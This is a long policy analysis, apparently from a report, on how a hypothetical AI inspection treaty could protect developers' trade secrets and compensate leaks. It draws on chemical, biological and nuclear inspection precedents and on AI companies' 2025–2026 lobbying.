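Governments that receive confidential reports can leak them too. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report that the OPCW had commissioned after the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Lavrov cited traces of a chemical called BZ as evidence against Britain's account, but the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample included to check the laboratory's work. There is no public record of any penalty for Russia. The OPCW can discipline an employee, but when a member state leaks, the Director-General can do little more than ask for an explanation and take the matter to the Executive Council.

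The American eavesdropping during the UN inspections in Iraq did more lasting damage. According to *The Washington Post*, US agencies kept the equipment hidden in the inspectors' remote monitoring system for almost three years without the UN's knowledge. The inspectors left Iraq just before American and British bombing in December 1998. Newspapers reported the spying after they had left, and Iraq didn't let inspectors return until November 2002. The spying was only one reason, but it gave Iraq a good argument for keeping them out.

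Nobody was publicly punished for the spying. The UN replaced the inspection commission with a new one, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. An AI inspectorate should likewise employ its own inspectors from the start. It should also let the host examine every device that inspectors leave behind, because a monitoring system on a data centre's cables could collect far more than any inspector could remember.

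### Waiving an inspector's immunity

Inspectors need immunity because a government might otherwise arrest one who had found a violation. But immunity also protects an inspector who sells a trade secret. Under the CWC's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW Director-General may waive an inspector's immunity in cases of serious breach. The OPCW's confidentiality policy narrows this to cases where investigators have established who was responsible and the breach has caused damage. The inspector may also be able to appeal the waiver.

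A prosecutor then needs a law to apply and a suspect to put on trial. American law makes it a crime to disclose companies' confidential information from chemical inspections. The law covers OPCW staff and allows the government to confiscate an offender's property. But the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, so an inspector who went home to either country would probably never stand trial.

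The Director-General also has a conflict of interest, since a trial would embarrass the organisation. An independent panel could decide on waivers instead, and require one whenever the evidence met a fixed standard. The panel should be able to insist on a trial in a neutral country, in case the accusing government really wants to punish the inspector for an unwelcome report.

Even a conviction would do little to compensate the company, because an inspector who earned $130,000 a year couldn't pay for a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

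### A commission that companies can't use

The Confidentiality Annex also provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. Under the annex, disputes between a state and the OPCW go to a standing Confidentiality Commission, which states can also use for disputes with each other. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) allow only the Director-General, a member state or the members' conference to start a case. A company may speak only if the commission decides that the company has a substantial interest.

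The accused side has 30 days to answer a claim, and the commission must offer mediation within another 21 days. If mediation fails, a panel of five may hear the case, and each side must prove the facts it relies on. The final report can estimate the damage and recommend a remedy, but it binds the parties only if they agreed to arbitration. The parties pay the costs.

Bringing a claim creates new risks for the secret. The commission has 20 members, who in 2025 included nationals of China and Russia but no American, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). If all 20 read the fictional developer's method and each had the 1% chance of leaking it assumed earlier for inspectors, the chance of another leak would be

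1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

With a panel of five, it would be about 5%. A commission for AI disputes should use small panels and have them read the method at the developer's site.

There is no public record of the Confidentiality Commission ever deciding a case. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that member states noted the Commission's latest report in November 2025, but it describes no dispute. Leaks of company secrets may be rare, or governments may rarely bring cases because the most they can count on is a recommendation.

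The treaty therefore gives a company no claim of its own against the OPCW, and the OPCW's policy leaves compensation to individual states. A developer that rented chips in three countries could have different rights depending on which country the inspection took place in.

### Suing an international organisation

A company might instead try to sue the inspecting body in a national court. American law long seemed to give international organisations almost complete immunity, but in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that they have only as much immunity as foreign governments. Indian farmers and fishermen had sued the corporation, a development bank, over pollution from a power plant it had financed. Foreign governments can be sued over their commercial activities in the United States, so the ruling seemed to make international organisations much easier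 to sue.

The plaintiffs still lost, because an appeals court found in 2021 that their case was really about what had happened at the plant in India, not anything the corporation had done in the United States. A company suing an AI inspectorate would have a different problem, which is that inspecting a data centre under a treaty isn't a commercial activity, even if the result has commercial value. A treaty can also grant an organisation fuller immunity than the general law does, and governments would probably insist on that.

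European courts pay more attention to whether the victim has any other remedy. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two contractors who had worked at the European Space Agency's control centre in Darmstadt asked German courts to recognise them as agency employees. The courts refused because of the agency's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this, partly because the agency's own appeals board gave the two a reasonable alternative.

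A developer with no access to a tribunal could try to use that reasoning against an AI inspectorate based in Europe, though its chances would be uncertain. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity from a lawsuit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, and held that the lack of another remedy didn't automatically override immunity. But that case concerned a peacekeeping mission, and a judge might expect more from a permanent inspectorate that handles trade secrets every week. The treaty's drafters could avoid the argument by creating a tribunal to hear companies' claims.

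### The American guarantee

The United States has already partly solved this problem for its chemical companies. Under the law that implements the CWC, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company can sue the United States if an OPCW inspector takes or discloses its proprietary information, and the government can't use sovereign immunity as a defence.

The company must give at least a year's notice before it files a claim in the Court of Federal Claims for a taking of property. During that year, the government has to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. The company then has to present enough evidence to support a finding that an inspector caused the loss. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

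After paying the company, the government is supposed to recover the money. If the inspector leaked the information on a foreign state's orders and that state refuses to reimburse the government, the government can sue it. It must also impose sanctions lasting at least ten years on the responsible inspector and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. These include blocking their assets, refusing them controlled exports and cutting off loans from American banks. Foreign governments that knowingly helped face other sanctions for at least five years, although the President can waive these on national security grounds. Full repayment can end the sanctions early.

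The inspected company can also sue a foreign firm directly for acquiring or using the stolen information. An AI treaty law should include this right, because the firm that benefits is more likely to be able to pay damages than the inspector who leaked the information.

This is a much better position than the CWC itself gives a company. The law also bars the United States from requiring a company to give up its constitutional rights in return for a government contract, which would matter to AI developers that sell to the Pentagon. But no payment for a leaked secret seems to have been reported under the law, so nobody knows how generously a court would apply it. The one-year wait is also far too long for AI methods, which quickly become outdated. Ninety days would give diplomats time to ask for an explanation without delaying the claim until the secret was out of date.

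Without such a law, a developer would have to rely mainly on the Constitution's protection against uncompensated takings. In the *Monsanto* case, that protection depended on when a company submitted its data. The pesticide law had guaranteed confidentiality only for data that companies submitted between 1972 and 1978. After 1978, companies had notice under the law that the agency might use and disclose some of the data. The Court found that a company that submitted data despite this notice couldn't later claim a taking.

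A government could try to escape liability for AI inspections by issuing a similar warning. It would have a weaker case, because Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily to sell pesticides, while an AI developer would have to admit inspectors or break the law. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' secret ingredient lists. A government might still argue that training very large models is a privilege, and that it can require inspections in return.

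American courts also usually require a taking to result from something that officials had authority to do, and a foreign inspector who sells a secret has no such authority. The chemical law therefore treats anything an inspector does under colour of the convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. An AI treaty law would need the same provision.

### What the stolen method is worth

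A company claiming damages would argue for a higher price than the $2 per chip-hour assumed so far. At $3, the fictional developer's run cost

120 million chip-hours × $3 = $360 million.

A rival with the stolen method can do a similar run for $180 million instead of $360 million. Over five runs, it saves $900 million.

The OPCW's annual budget is roughly €85 million, or about $100 million, so this one claim would equal about nine years of its budget. If an AI inspectorate of similar size were liable for leaks, one inspector's leak could bankrupt it, and a hostile government might arrange a leak to do so. This is a fair reason to protect the organisation from lawsuits. But an organisation that never pays for leaks has less reason to prevent them, so members could at least cut its management's pay or replace its head after a serious failure.

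The rival's lawyers would dispute the $900 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the figure falls to $600 million. They would also argue that the rival would soon have found the method itself. If it starts a new run every six months and would have needed a year to find the method, the leak helped it with only two runs, and the saving is $360 million. American courts often limit trade secret damages to the head start that the secret gave.

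The developer can still use its method, so its loss isn't the same as the rival's saving. The loss is mainly the sales it would have made to customers who switched to the cheaper rival. This could be much smaller than $900 million if the rival serves another market, or larger if the developer had to cut its prices to compete.

American courts disagree about when the owner of a trade secret can recover the costs that a thief avoided by stealing it. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), an appeals court in New York threw out a $285 million award for development costs that Syntel had avoided, because TriZetto could still use its secrets and an injunction already prevented further harm. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court in Chicago let Motorola recover research costs that Hytera, its Chinese competitor, had avoided.

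The Motorola case also shows how long recovery can take. Hytera hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia in 2008, and they brought thousands of confidential files with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it about $765 million, which the courts later reduced. Although Motorola had evidence of copied files, the main appeal ended only in 2024, 16 years after the engineers were hired. The court allowed trade secret damages for sales outside the United States because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. An AI company could use that precedent against a foreign rival that sold its model to Americans.

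Besides awarding money, a court could order the rival to stop using the method. Treaty inspectors would be unusually well placed to check that it had obeyed, but they would have to read the rival's training code, which would expose the rival to the same risk the developer had complained about. If the secret had become public, an order against one company would be pointless. Four competitors might then save $900 million each, and none would have done anything wrong by reading the method online.

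### When the rival may have found it independently

Trade secret law allows anyone to discover the same thing through their own work. In the fictional case, the rival may also have inferred from the developer's declared figures that training on fewer tokens per parameter was worth testing.

Under the American law on chemical inspections, a court must consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the rival was to find the method without help. As an example, assume that each of the three inspectors has a 1% chance of leaking the method, about 3% in total, and that the rival would certainly use a leaked method. The example ignores the developer's own employees for now.

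If the rival had a 20% chance of discovering the method independently that year, then the probability that its use of the method resulted from a leak is

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20) ≈ 13%.

If the method was so odd that the rival had only a 1% chance of finding it, the probability rises to about 76%:

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 76%.

The same evidence would therefore fail the usual civil standard of more than 50% for an obvious method but easily meet it for a strange one. The probability for the strange method would also fall sharply if many employees knew about it. A tribunal should shift the burden of proof only after the company shows why others were unlikely to find the method and that its own staff weren't the source.

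Only the rival can show how it got the method. Honest research usually leaves a trail of proposals, failed experiments and arguments between colleagues. A treaty could require every developer to deposit a daily hash of its research records, as the treaty might already require for training logs. In a dispute, the rival would produce the original records, and a clean team of engineers would check them against the hashes and look for work on the method that predates the inspection. The team would report only whether it had found such work, so neither company would learn the other's secrets.

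Dated records would clear an innocent rival quickly, but they are weaker evidence of guilt. A dishonest company could stage a few experiments after receiving the leak and then pretend to discover the method. Inventing a convincing history from before the inspection would be harder, because the company would have had to deposit the hashes at the time. Some researchers write nothing down until an idea works, so a missing trail shouldn't settle the case on its own. A refusal to produce the records should count heavily against the rival.

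This depends on the rival's country being a member of the treaty. If it isn't, the developer will probably have to rely on a witness, an intercepted message or one of the dummy settings.

### Who should pay

States could compensate companies in at least four ways:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who proves the leak | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State guarantee | Taxpayers in the inspected country, who may recover the money later | The company makes an initial case, then the government has to disprove it | Several years under the American model; less with a shorter notice period |
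| Pooled fund | All inspected developers, through a levy | The company, to whatever standard the fund sets | Months |
| Insurance | An insurer, in return for premiums | The company, under the terms of its policy | Months, unless the insurer disputes the claim |
| Arbitration against the user | The company that used the secret | The owner, but the rival must produce its research records | One to two years |

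A state guarantee is the most reliable source of money because governments, unlike inspectorates, can pay $900 million. It also gives the state a reason to object to careless inspectors. However, the company would be suing its own government, which might also be its regulator and one of its largest customers. Smaller countries with large data centres might also refuse to guarantee secrets worth more than their whole technology budget.

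The compensation system for oil tanker spills is a precedent for a pooled fund. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund, which compensates people harmed by spills without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Its limit for one spill is somewhat under $300 million (203 million special drawing rights, a unit based on major currencies).

A similar fund for AI would be cheap on average. The earlier estimate, for inspectors who each stay seven years, was a 6% chance of a leak at each developer over 14 years, or about 0.4% a year. For five developers and a loss of $900 million per leak, the expected cost is about $19 million a year, or just under $4 million per developer. But a fund that collected only that much would take 47 years to save enough for one full payment. If a leak happened early, states would have to lend the fund the money.

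A fund could also make partial payments when the evidence is inconclusive. If the probability of a leak were 13%, it might pay 13% of the loss, or about $120 million. This is fairer than paying nothing in every doubtful case, but it would tempt developers to file a claim whenever a competitor improved. The fund should therefore pay nothing below some minimum probability, such as 25%, and charge companies that make frivolous claims for the investigation.

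Private insurance is unlikely to cover much of the loss. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and AI inspections have produced none. The insurer would also need to know what the secret was worth, so the developer would have to show it to another outsider. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, so insurers might well refuse to cover leaks arranged by governments. A developer could still buy a smaller policy for its legal and investigation costs.

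Arbitration is the only one of these schemes that takes the money from the company that benefited. American pesticide law has used a version of it for decades. A company that relies on a competitor's test data must offer to pay for it, and if the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. This works because nobody disputes who used the data. In a leak case, the arbitrator would also have to decide whether the rival had received the secret. Courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, must enforce foreign arbitral awards under a treaty, though they can refuse on grounds such as public policy.

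A combination would probably work best. The pooled fund could pay up to $360 million, the cost of one run, within six months of a finding that a leak was more likely than not. The inspected state would guarantee the fund's debts. The developer would then hand over its claim against the rival to the fund. The fund would take the claim to arbitration and keep any money recovered up to the amount it had paid, and the rest would go to the developer.

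The rival would be contributing to a fund that might later pursue it, so it would have reason to keep good research records but also to delay handing them over. The treaty should therefore require it to produce them within 30 days. If the fictional rival's records showed experiments with fewer tokens eight months before the inspection, and the hashes matched, the fund would reject the developer's claim, even though the developer had lost its lead. If the records began only two months after the inspection, the fund would have enough evidence to start investigating which of the three inspectors had spoken to the rival.

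## Why companies resist inspection or try to shape it

A compensation fund would help the fictional developer only after a leak, and only if the evidence pointed to an inspector. While governments are still negotiating the treaty, the developer has to decide whether to support inspections, oppose them or lobby for rules that suit it. Its choice depends on how much it could lose from inspections and whether its competitors would have to accept them too.

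### A company's calculation

Suppose inspectors come once a year, and the developer puts the chance that a visit leaks its best method at 2%. It values the method at $900 million, the opening figure in its damages claim. The expected loss per inspection is

0.02 × $900 million = $18 million.

This estimate is pessimistic. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one leak in 14 years would be about 25%, compared with the 6% calculated earlier for inspectors who stay seven years. A court might also value the method at much less. But a company deciding whether to fight a treaty will probably plan for a bad case.

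Inspections take up staff time, which costs a company less than leaks, and can cause delays, which can cost more. If 40 employees each spend ten days on the inspection, at $5,000 per person per day, the company spends $2 million. If the inspection delays a new model that would have earned $10 million a day by two days, the company loses $20 million. The loss from delay would be smaller, perhaps $5 million, if competitors also had to wait for inspectors, because fewer customers would switch in the meantime.

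A developer gains mainly from inspections of its competitors, because a treaty limit holds it back whether or not they obey. Suppose a rival's secret violation would cost the developer $600 million in sales, and inspections would cut the chance of one from 10% to 3% a year. The inspections would then be worth 0.07 × $600 million, or $42 million a year, to the developer.

| Yearly effect on the developer ($ million) | Inspectors visit only this developer | Inspectors visit its rivals too |
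|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from leaks | −18 | −18 |
| Staff time | −2 | −2 |
| Delay | −20 | −5 |
| Fewer violations by rivals | 0 | +42 |
| Total | −40 | +17 |

Most of these inputs are invented, but they show why a company's position can look inconsistent. The developer would do best if inspectors visited only its rivals, because it would gain $42 million and pay nothing. It would rather have universal inspection (+17) than none (0), and would least like to be the only company inspected (−40). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company is better off avoiding inspection whatever its rivals do, but all of them are better off if nobody can avoid it. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds the whole industry, refuse to admit inspectors until it passes, and lobby for an exemption while legislators are writing it.

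The result also depends on how effective the inspections are. Universal inspection costs the developer $25 million, so it must lower the chance of a rival's violation by at least 4.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it lowered that chance only from 10% to 8%, the developer would lose $13 million a year. An American company that expects Chinese officials to hide violations, or a Chinese company that expects the same of American officials, therefore has a good commercial reason to oppose the treaty.

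The table leaves out some effects that are harder to price. Hospitals and banks may trust a model more if outsiders have inspected its developer, and a treaty might give the developer access to foreign markets. Accepting moderate rules now may prevent harsher ones after an accident. But engineers may try fewer things if they have to explain every change of plan to an inspector.

### Developers, cloud providers, chip makers and Chinese firms

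A leading developer has more valuable secrets than a weaker one. If a weaker company's best method is worth $100 million, its expected loss from leaks is only $2 million per inspection. The leader may also believe its lead will last. Daley points out that if a large enough lead in AI brings a decisive and durable advantage, a country that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has little reason to take part. The same applies to companies, except that the leader might support a rule that stopped everyone at today's level, along with the inspections that came with it, because the rule would preserve its position.

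Cloud providers have fewer secrets of their own and mostly risk losing customers, who could move to a provider outside the treaty. Large providers have sometimes favoured checks on customers, as when Microsoft proposed in May 2023 that companies running data centres for the most powerful models be required to know who their customers are. But when the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify foreign customers and report their large training runs, technology trade groups objected to the cost, the risk to privacy and the likely loss of business to foreign providers. As of June 2026 American providers still had no binding duty to verify foreign customers or report those runs. A treaty that covered all the main cloud-providing countries would address the concern about lost business, but not the concerns about cost and privacy.

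Chip makers sell to rival countries, so a monitoring feature that reassures one government may lead another to ban the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips, because hackers and hostile states could use them too. This is a serious engineering objection that also protected Nvidia's sales, but it applies much less to a feature that only reports a chip's location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for this, but installation was optional, so smugglers would leave it off. If a treaty required monitored chips everywhere, buyers couldn't avoid them by going to a competitor. Baker and colleagues estimate that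 replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion, which would be revenue for whoever made the new ones.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so inspectors could hardly leak those. Their chips may be more sensitive, because American rules restrict which chips these companies can buy or rent, and an inspector who reads serial numbers could expose a supplier. Chinese firms can't campaign openly against a treaty that Beijing has signed, so they would probably resist more quietly, if at all, through incomplete records and help from local officials. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting pollution and switching off air monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that depends on one AI company might do something similar. But Chinese firms could gain more than American ones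 if the treaty came with better access to chips and foreign customers.

### Chemical companies helped to write the rules

In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, credits this decision with building trust over several years. The association's members made more than 90% of the country's basic chemicals. They helped draft the confidentiality rules and then tested them in seven full trial inspections, according to a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* (1997).

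The chemical industry wanted to keep its trade secrets, limit paperwork and continue trading. It obtained site agreements, managed access and high thresholds, and negotiators exempted oil refineries and makers of explosives and plastics. In return, the industry accepted routine inspections and the possibility of a challenge inspection at short notice. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies. More than 90% of them would only have to fill in a two-page form each year, and about 140 were likely to face routine inspections.

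Chemical companies had far more to gain from market access than from catching a competitor making nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $500 million to $600 million of American companies' trade a year would be at risk if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty.

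Opponents thought that large companies were seeking an advantage over smaller ones. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's argument that big companies cope well with regulation and that this keeps smaller ones out of the market. Helms added that the industry association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect between 3,000 and 8,000 businesses. The association's president, Fred Webber, replied that a third of its members had annual sales below $100 million. The main small-business lobby also said it did not oppose the treaty or expect it to affect its members. The charge of self-interest was therefore fairly weak in this case, since the thresholds that the industry had helped negotiate also spared most small firms.

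The worry about spying was stronger. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the senators about a mock inspection of a plant that made rocket propellant. Samples taken outside the building revealed the ingredients and much of the process. William Reinsch, of the Commerce Department, answered that escorts had procedures to limit what the inspectors' instruments would show. Bailey replied that inspectors could collect samples secretly, for example with a device hidden in a pen. They were arguing mainly about challenge inspections, which no state has ever demanded, so nobody knows who was right.

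Legislators can be more protective of companies' secrets than the companies themselves, as the chemical weapons treaty seems to show. After the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, Congress worked on the exemptions described earlier, which let the President refuse an inspection and keep samples in the country. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the chemical industry had already accepted the treaty's inspection rules without these exemptions, and warned that other countries would copy them.

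### Drug companies refused routine visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. When states began to negotiate one in 1995, American drug companies accepted yearly declarations and inspections prompted by an accusation, but rejected visits to companies that nobody had accused. Their trade association, PhRMA, wanted three-quarters of a governing council to approve each accusation before an inspection, and the inspected company to have the final say on what was proprietary. PhRMA and the main biotechnology association had both supported the chemical weapons treaty, so these companies didn't oppose all inspections.

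One reason drug companies differed from chemical companies was the size of their secrets. Chemical inspectors look for tonnes of material. Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, notes that an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes, so a thief would need only a trace of a company's engineered strain. Tucker mentions that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin have been valued at more than $1 billion. AI developers' secrets are similarly compact, since their best methods fit in a notebook. Drug companies also feared for their reputations, because the public might assume that any company being inspected was making biological weapons.

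The White House handled these fears badly, announcing a negotiating position in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA. By August 2000, relations had improved enough for industry representatives and arms-control advocates to publish a joint proposal in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). The two sides agreed that site managers, rather than the government, should decide how to manage access, and that companies should be able to comment on proposed inspectors. They still disagreed about visits that were not prompted by an accusation.

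The draft protocol reproduced in *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) contained most of the chemical treaty's protections for confidential information. Brown reports that visitors on an American trial visit to a government-owned site picked up only limited proprietary information, which suggested that managed access could work fairly well as protection. But the visitors became more suspicious about the areas they couldn't enter, even though the hosts offered alternatives, and they found it almost impossible to show that no weapons work had taken place.

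The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. BioCentury's *Biowarfare protocol threatens U.S. industry* (2001) reports American objections that the protocol could weaken defences against biological weapons and would expose drug companies. American officials also doubted that inspectors would catch a competent cheat. Other countries had also made agreement difficult. Russia opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, Pakistan wanted zones closed to inspectors, and several developing countries wanted to abolish Western export controls. The drug industry was only partly responsible for the failure.

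Drug companies avoided routine visits, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Unlike the chemical industry, they faced no loss of trade if the talks failed. They also didn't expect to lose sales to a competitor that was secretly making anthrax, so the $42 million entry in the fictional developer's table would have been zero for them.

### Nuclear companies narrowed the inspections

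The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but not in the five countries it recognised as having them. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their designs, while their American, British and Soviet competitors did not have to admit inspectors. A committee of IAEA members met 82 times, beginning in June 1970, to settle how the inspections would work.

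Ungerer, a West German diplomat who took part in the negotiations, lists in *Safeguards* (1971) what the industrial countries obtained. Inspectors would normally check a plant only at "strategic points" agreed with the state, and the agreement limited the number and length of inspections. States had to supply only the minimum information and could reject individual inspectors. Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wrote in the same collection that inspectors should treat a plant as a set of blocks and measure what entered and left each one, to keep the companies' work inside private. Cankaya and colleagues' device, which monitors only the cables leaving a data centre, uses much the same idea.

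Companies also wanted equal treatment. The United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to inspection, although the treaty didn't require it. Ungerer thought the fear of discrimination would not disappear entirely until these inspections were in place and companies had some experience of them. He added that several countries might not have ratified the treaty if the talks had failed.

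The drawbacks of this compromise became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when discoveries in Iraq highlighted the limits of the inspection system, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). Companies' secrecy was only part of the reason for those limits. The 1971 rules also allowed special inspections beyond the agreed points, but the IAEA had not used them in Iraq, and governments themselves wanted to keep inspectors at a distance. Agreement on wider access came only in 1997.

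| Industry | What it wanted | What it got | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Protected processes, little paperwork, continued trade | Site agreements, managed access, high thresholds, exemptions | Freedom from routine and short-notice inspections |
| Drug | Inspections only after an accusation, with the company judging what was secret | No inspections, because the protocol failed | An agreed procedure for clearing its name if someone accused it |
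| Nuclear | Protection from spying, and the same treatment as foreign competitors | Strategic points, inspection ceilings, American and British offers | Regular inspection of all declared nuclear material |

AI developers' secrets are as compact as a drug company's, which makes them harder to protect than most chemical processes. But AI developers have a stronger commercial reason than any of these industries to want their rivals inspected, because a competitor that breaks an AI treaty may gain a better product.

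### AI companies' politics in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and the people who run them have taken different sides on regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund of more than $100 million for candidates who favoured light rules. Anthropic supported California's AI regulation bill, SB 53, that year.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives of competing companies (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The prisoner's dilemma predicts such a request,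 since people who believe they can't safely stop alone have reason to ask for a way to stop together. But signing the letter didn't oblige anyone to use the tools or commit any company to admit inspectors.

Engineers who build verification tools expect companies to keep most of their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026) proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check, while developers withhold weights, training data and customers' data. Amodo, a hardware firm, is testing network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The published failures are especially useful because Amodo would profit from a treaty that relied on its products. Amodo also wants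 companies and governments to say which claims matter most, which would give companies an early chance to steer inspectors towards easy questions.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aviation. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei went further on 30 November 2026. He wanted the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts developing a model, and independent auditors with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei also announced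 that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI announced a similar step the same day.

A delay is better evidence of a company's sincerity than an essay because it costs the company money, but the company chooses how long the delay lasts and can end it at any time. Companies have the same control when they admit evaluators voluntarily. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggests that Amodei's September offer to admit evaluators might last because it could keep legislators away. Ough also notes that OpenAI announced a unit for controlling very advanced AI in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

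Anthropic's own draft bill was harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. It would have overridden some state laws and required no licence for evaluators. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

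There are reasonable arguments for such a bill. Companies would rather follow one national standard than fifty, and a company that has quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has, may want a judge to check an official's power to stop its product. Critics replied that the draft removed existing protections and offered too little in exchange. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing no law. He also published an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who had listed the bill among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. The others included computing deals worth $500 billion and a revised safety policy that dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that its risks were acceptable.

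Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but he defended its broader strategy of staying at the frontier and raising standards for everyone. He listed choices that had cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Export controls, for example, hold back Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced some of the decisions.

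A company's motives are hard to prove and don't settle whether a rule is good, so it is more useful to ask when the rule would help the company. Mandatory testing burdens every large developer on every model. A rule that makes it hard for the government to block a model helps a developer only when the government thinks its model is dangerous, so legislators should examine that part of a company's draft most closely. None of these American proposals would admit inspectors from China or an international body, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies would respond to treaty inspections.

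Companies that support a common slowdown also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

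American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railways that had lobbied against lorry firms. The protection doesn't cover a private agreement between competitors to slow down. Companies therefore have a respectable reason to prefer inspections required by a government over ones they arrange among themselves. They could also use this as an excuse for doing nothing until a treaty exists.

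### Testing a claim of secrecy

Inspectors can't know why a company wants to hide information, but they can ask whether its rivals already know it. Klotz and colleagues proposed borrowing a standard definition from commercial contracts. Information would not count as proprietary if it was public, if the inspectors could document that they already had it, or if they had lawfully received it from someone else.

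The definition misses techniques that every leading developer uses but none has published. A referee could check for these by collecting a sealed description of the disputed technique from each developer. If four out of five already used it, the claim of secrecy would be weak. The referee should give the count only to the inspectors, because a developer could use it to learn what its rivals are doing.

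Inspectors should also look at whether the company offers a substitute for the evidence it withholds. In the fictional case, the developer refused to hand over its training code but eventually let a trusted machine rerun parts of the training, as a company would if it really wanted to protect a method. A company that also rejected the rerun, the interviews and the deposited hashes would need to explain why. The substitute must still provide the evidence inspectors need, because the American trial visit showed that they may grow more suspicious when it doesn't. An honest company can also fail this test if nobody has yet invented a safe way to provide that evidence.

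Another test of a company's refusal is whether it would accept the same refusal from a competitor. The inspecting body could ask companies this before the first inspection, when none of them knows which will come under suspicion. Each developer would write down what evidence it would demand if a rival's network traffic changed for 200 hours and the rival wouldn't show its code. If the fictional developer had asked to interview the rival's engineers, it could hardly refuse to let inspectors interview its own.

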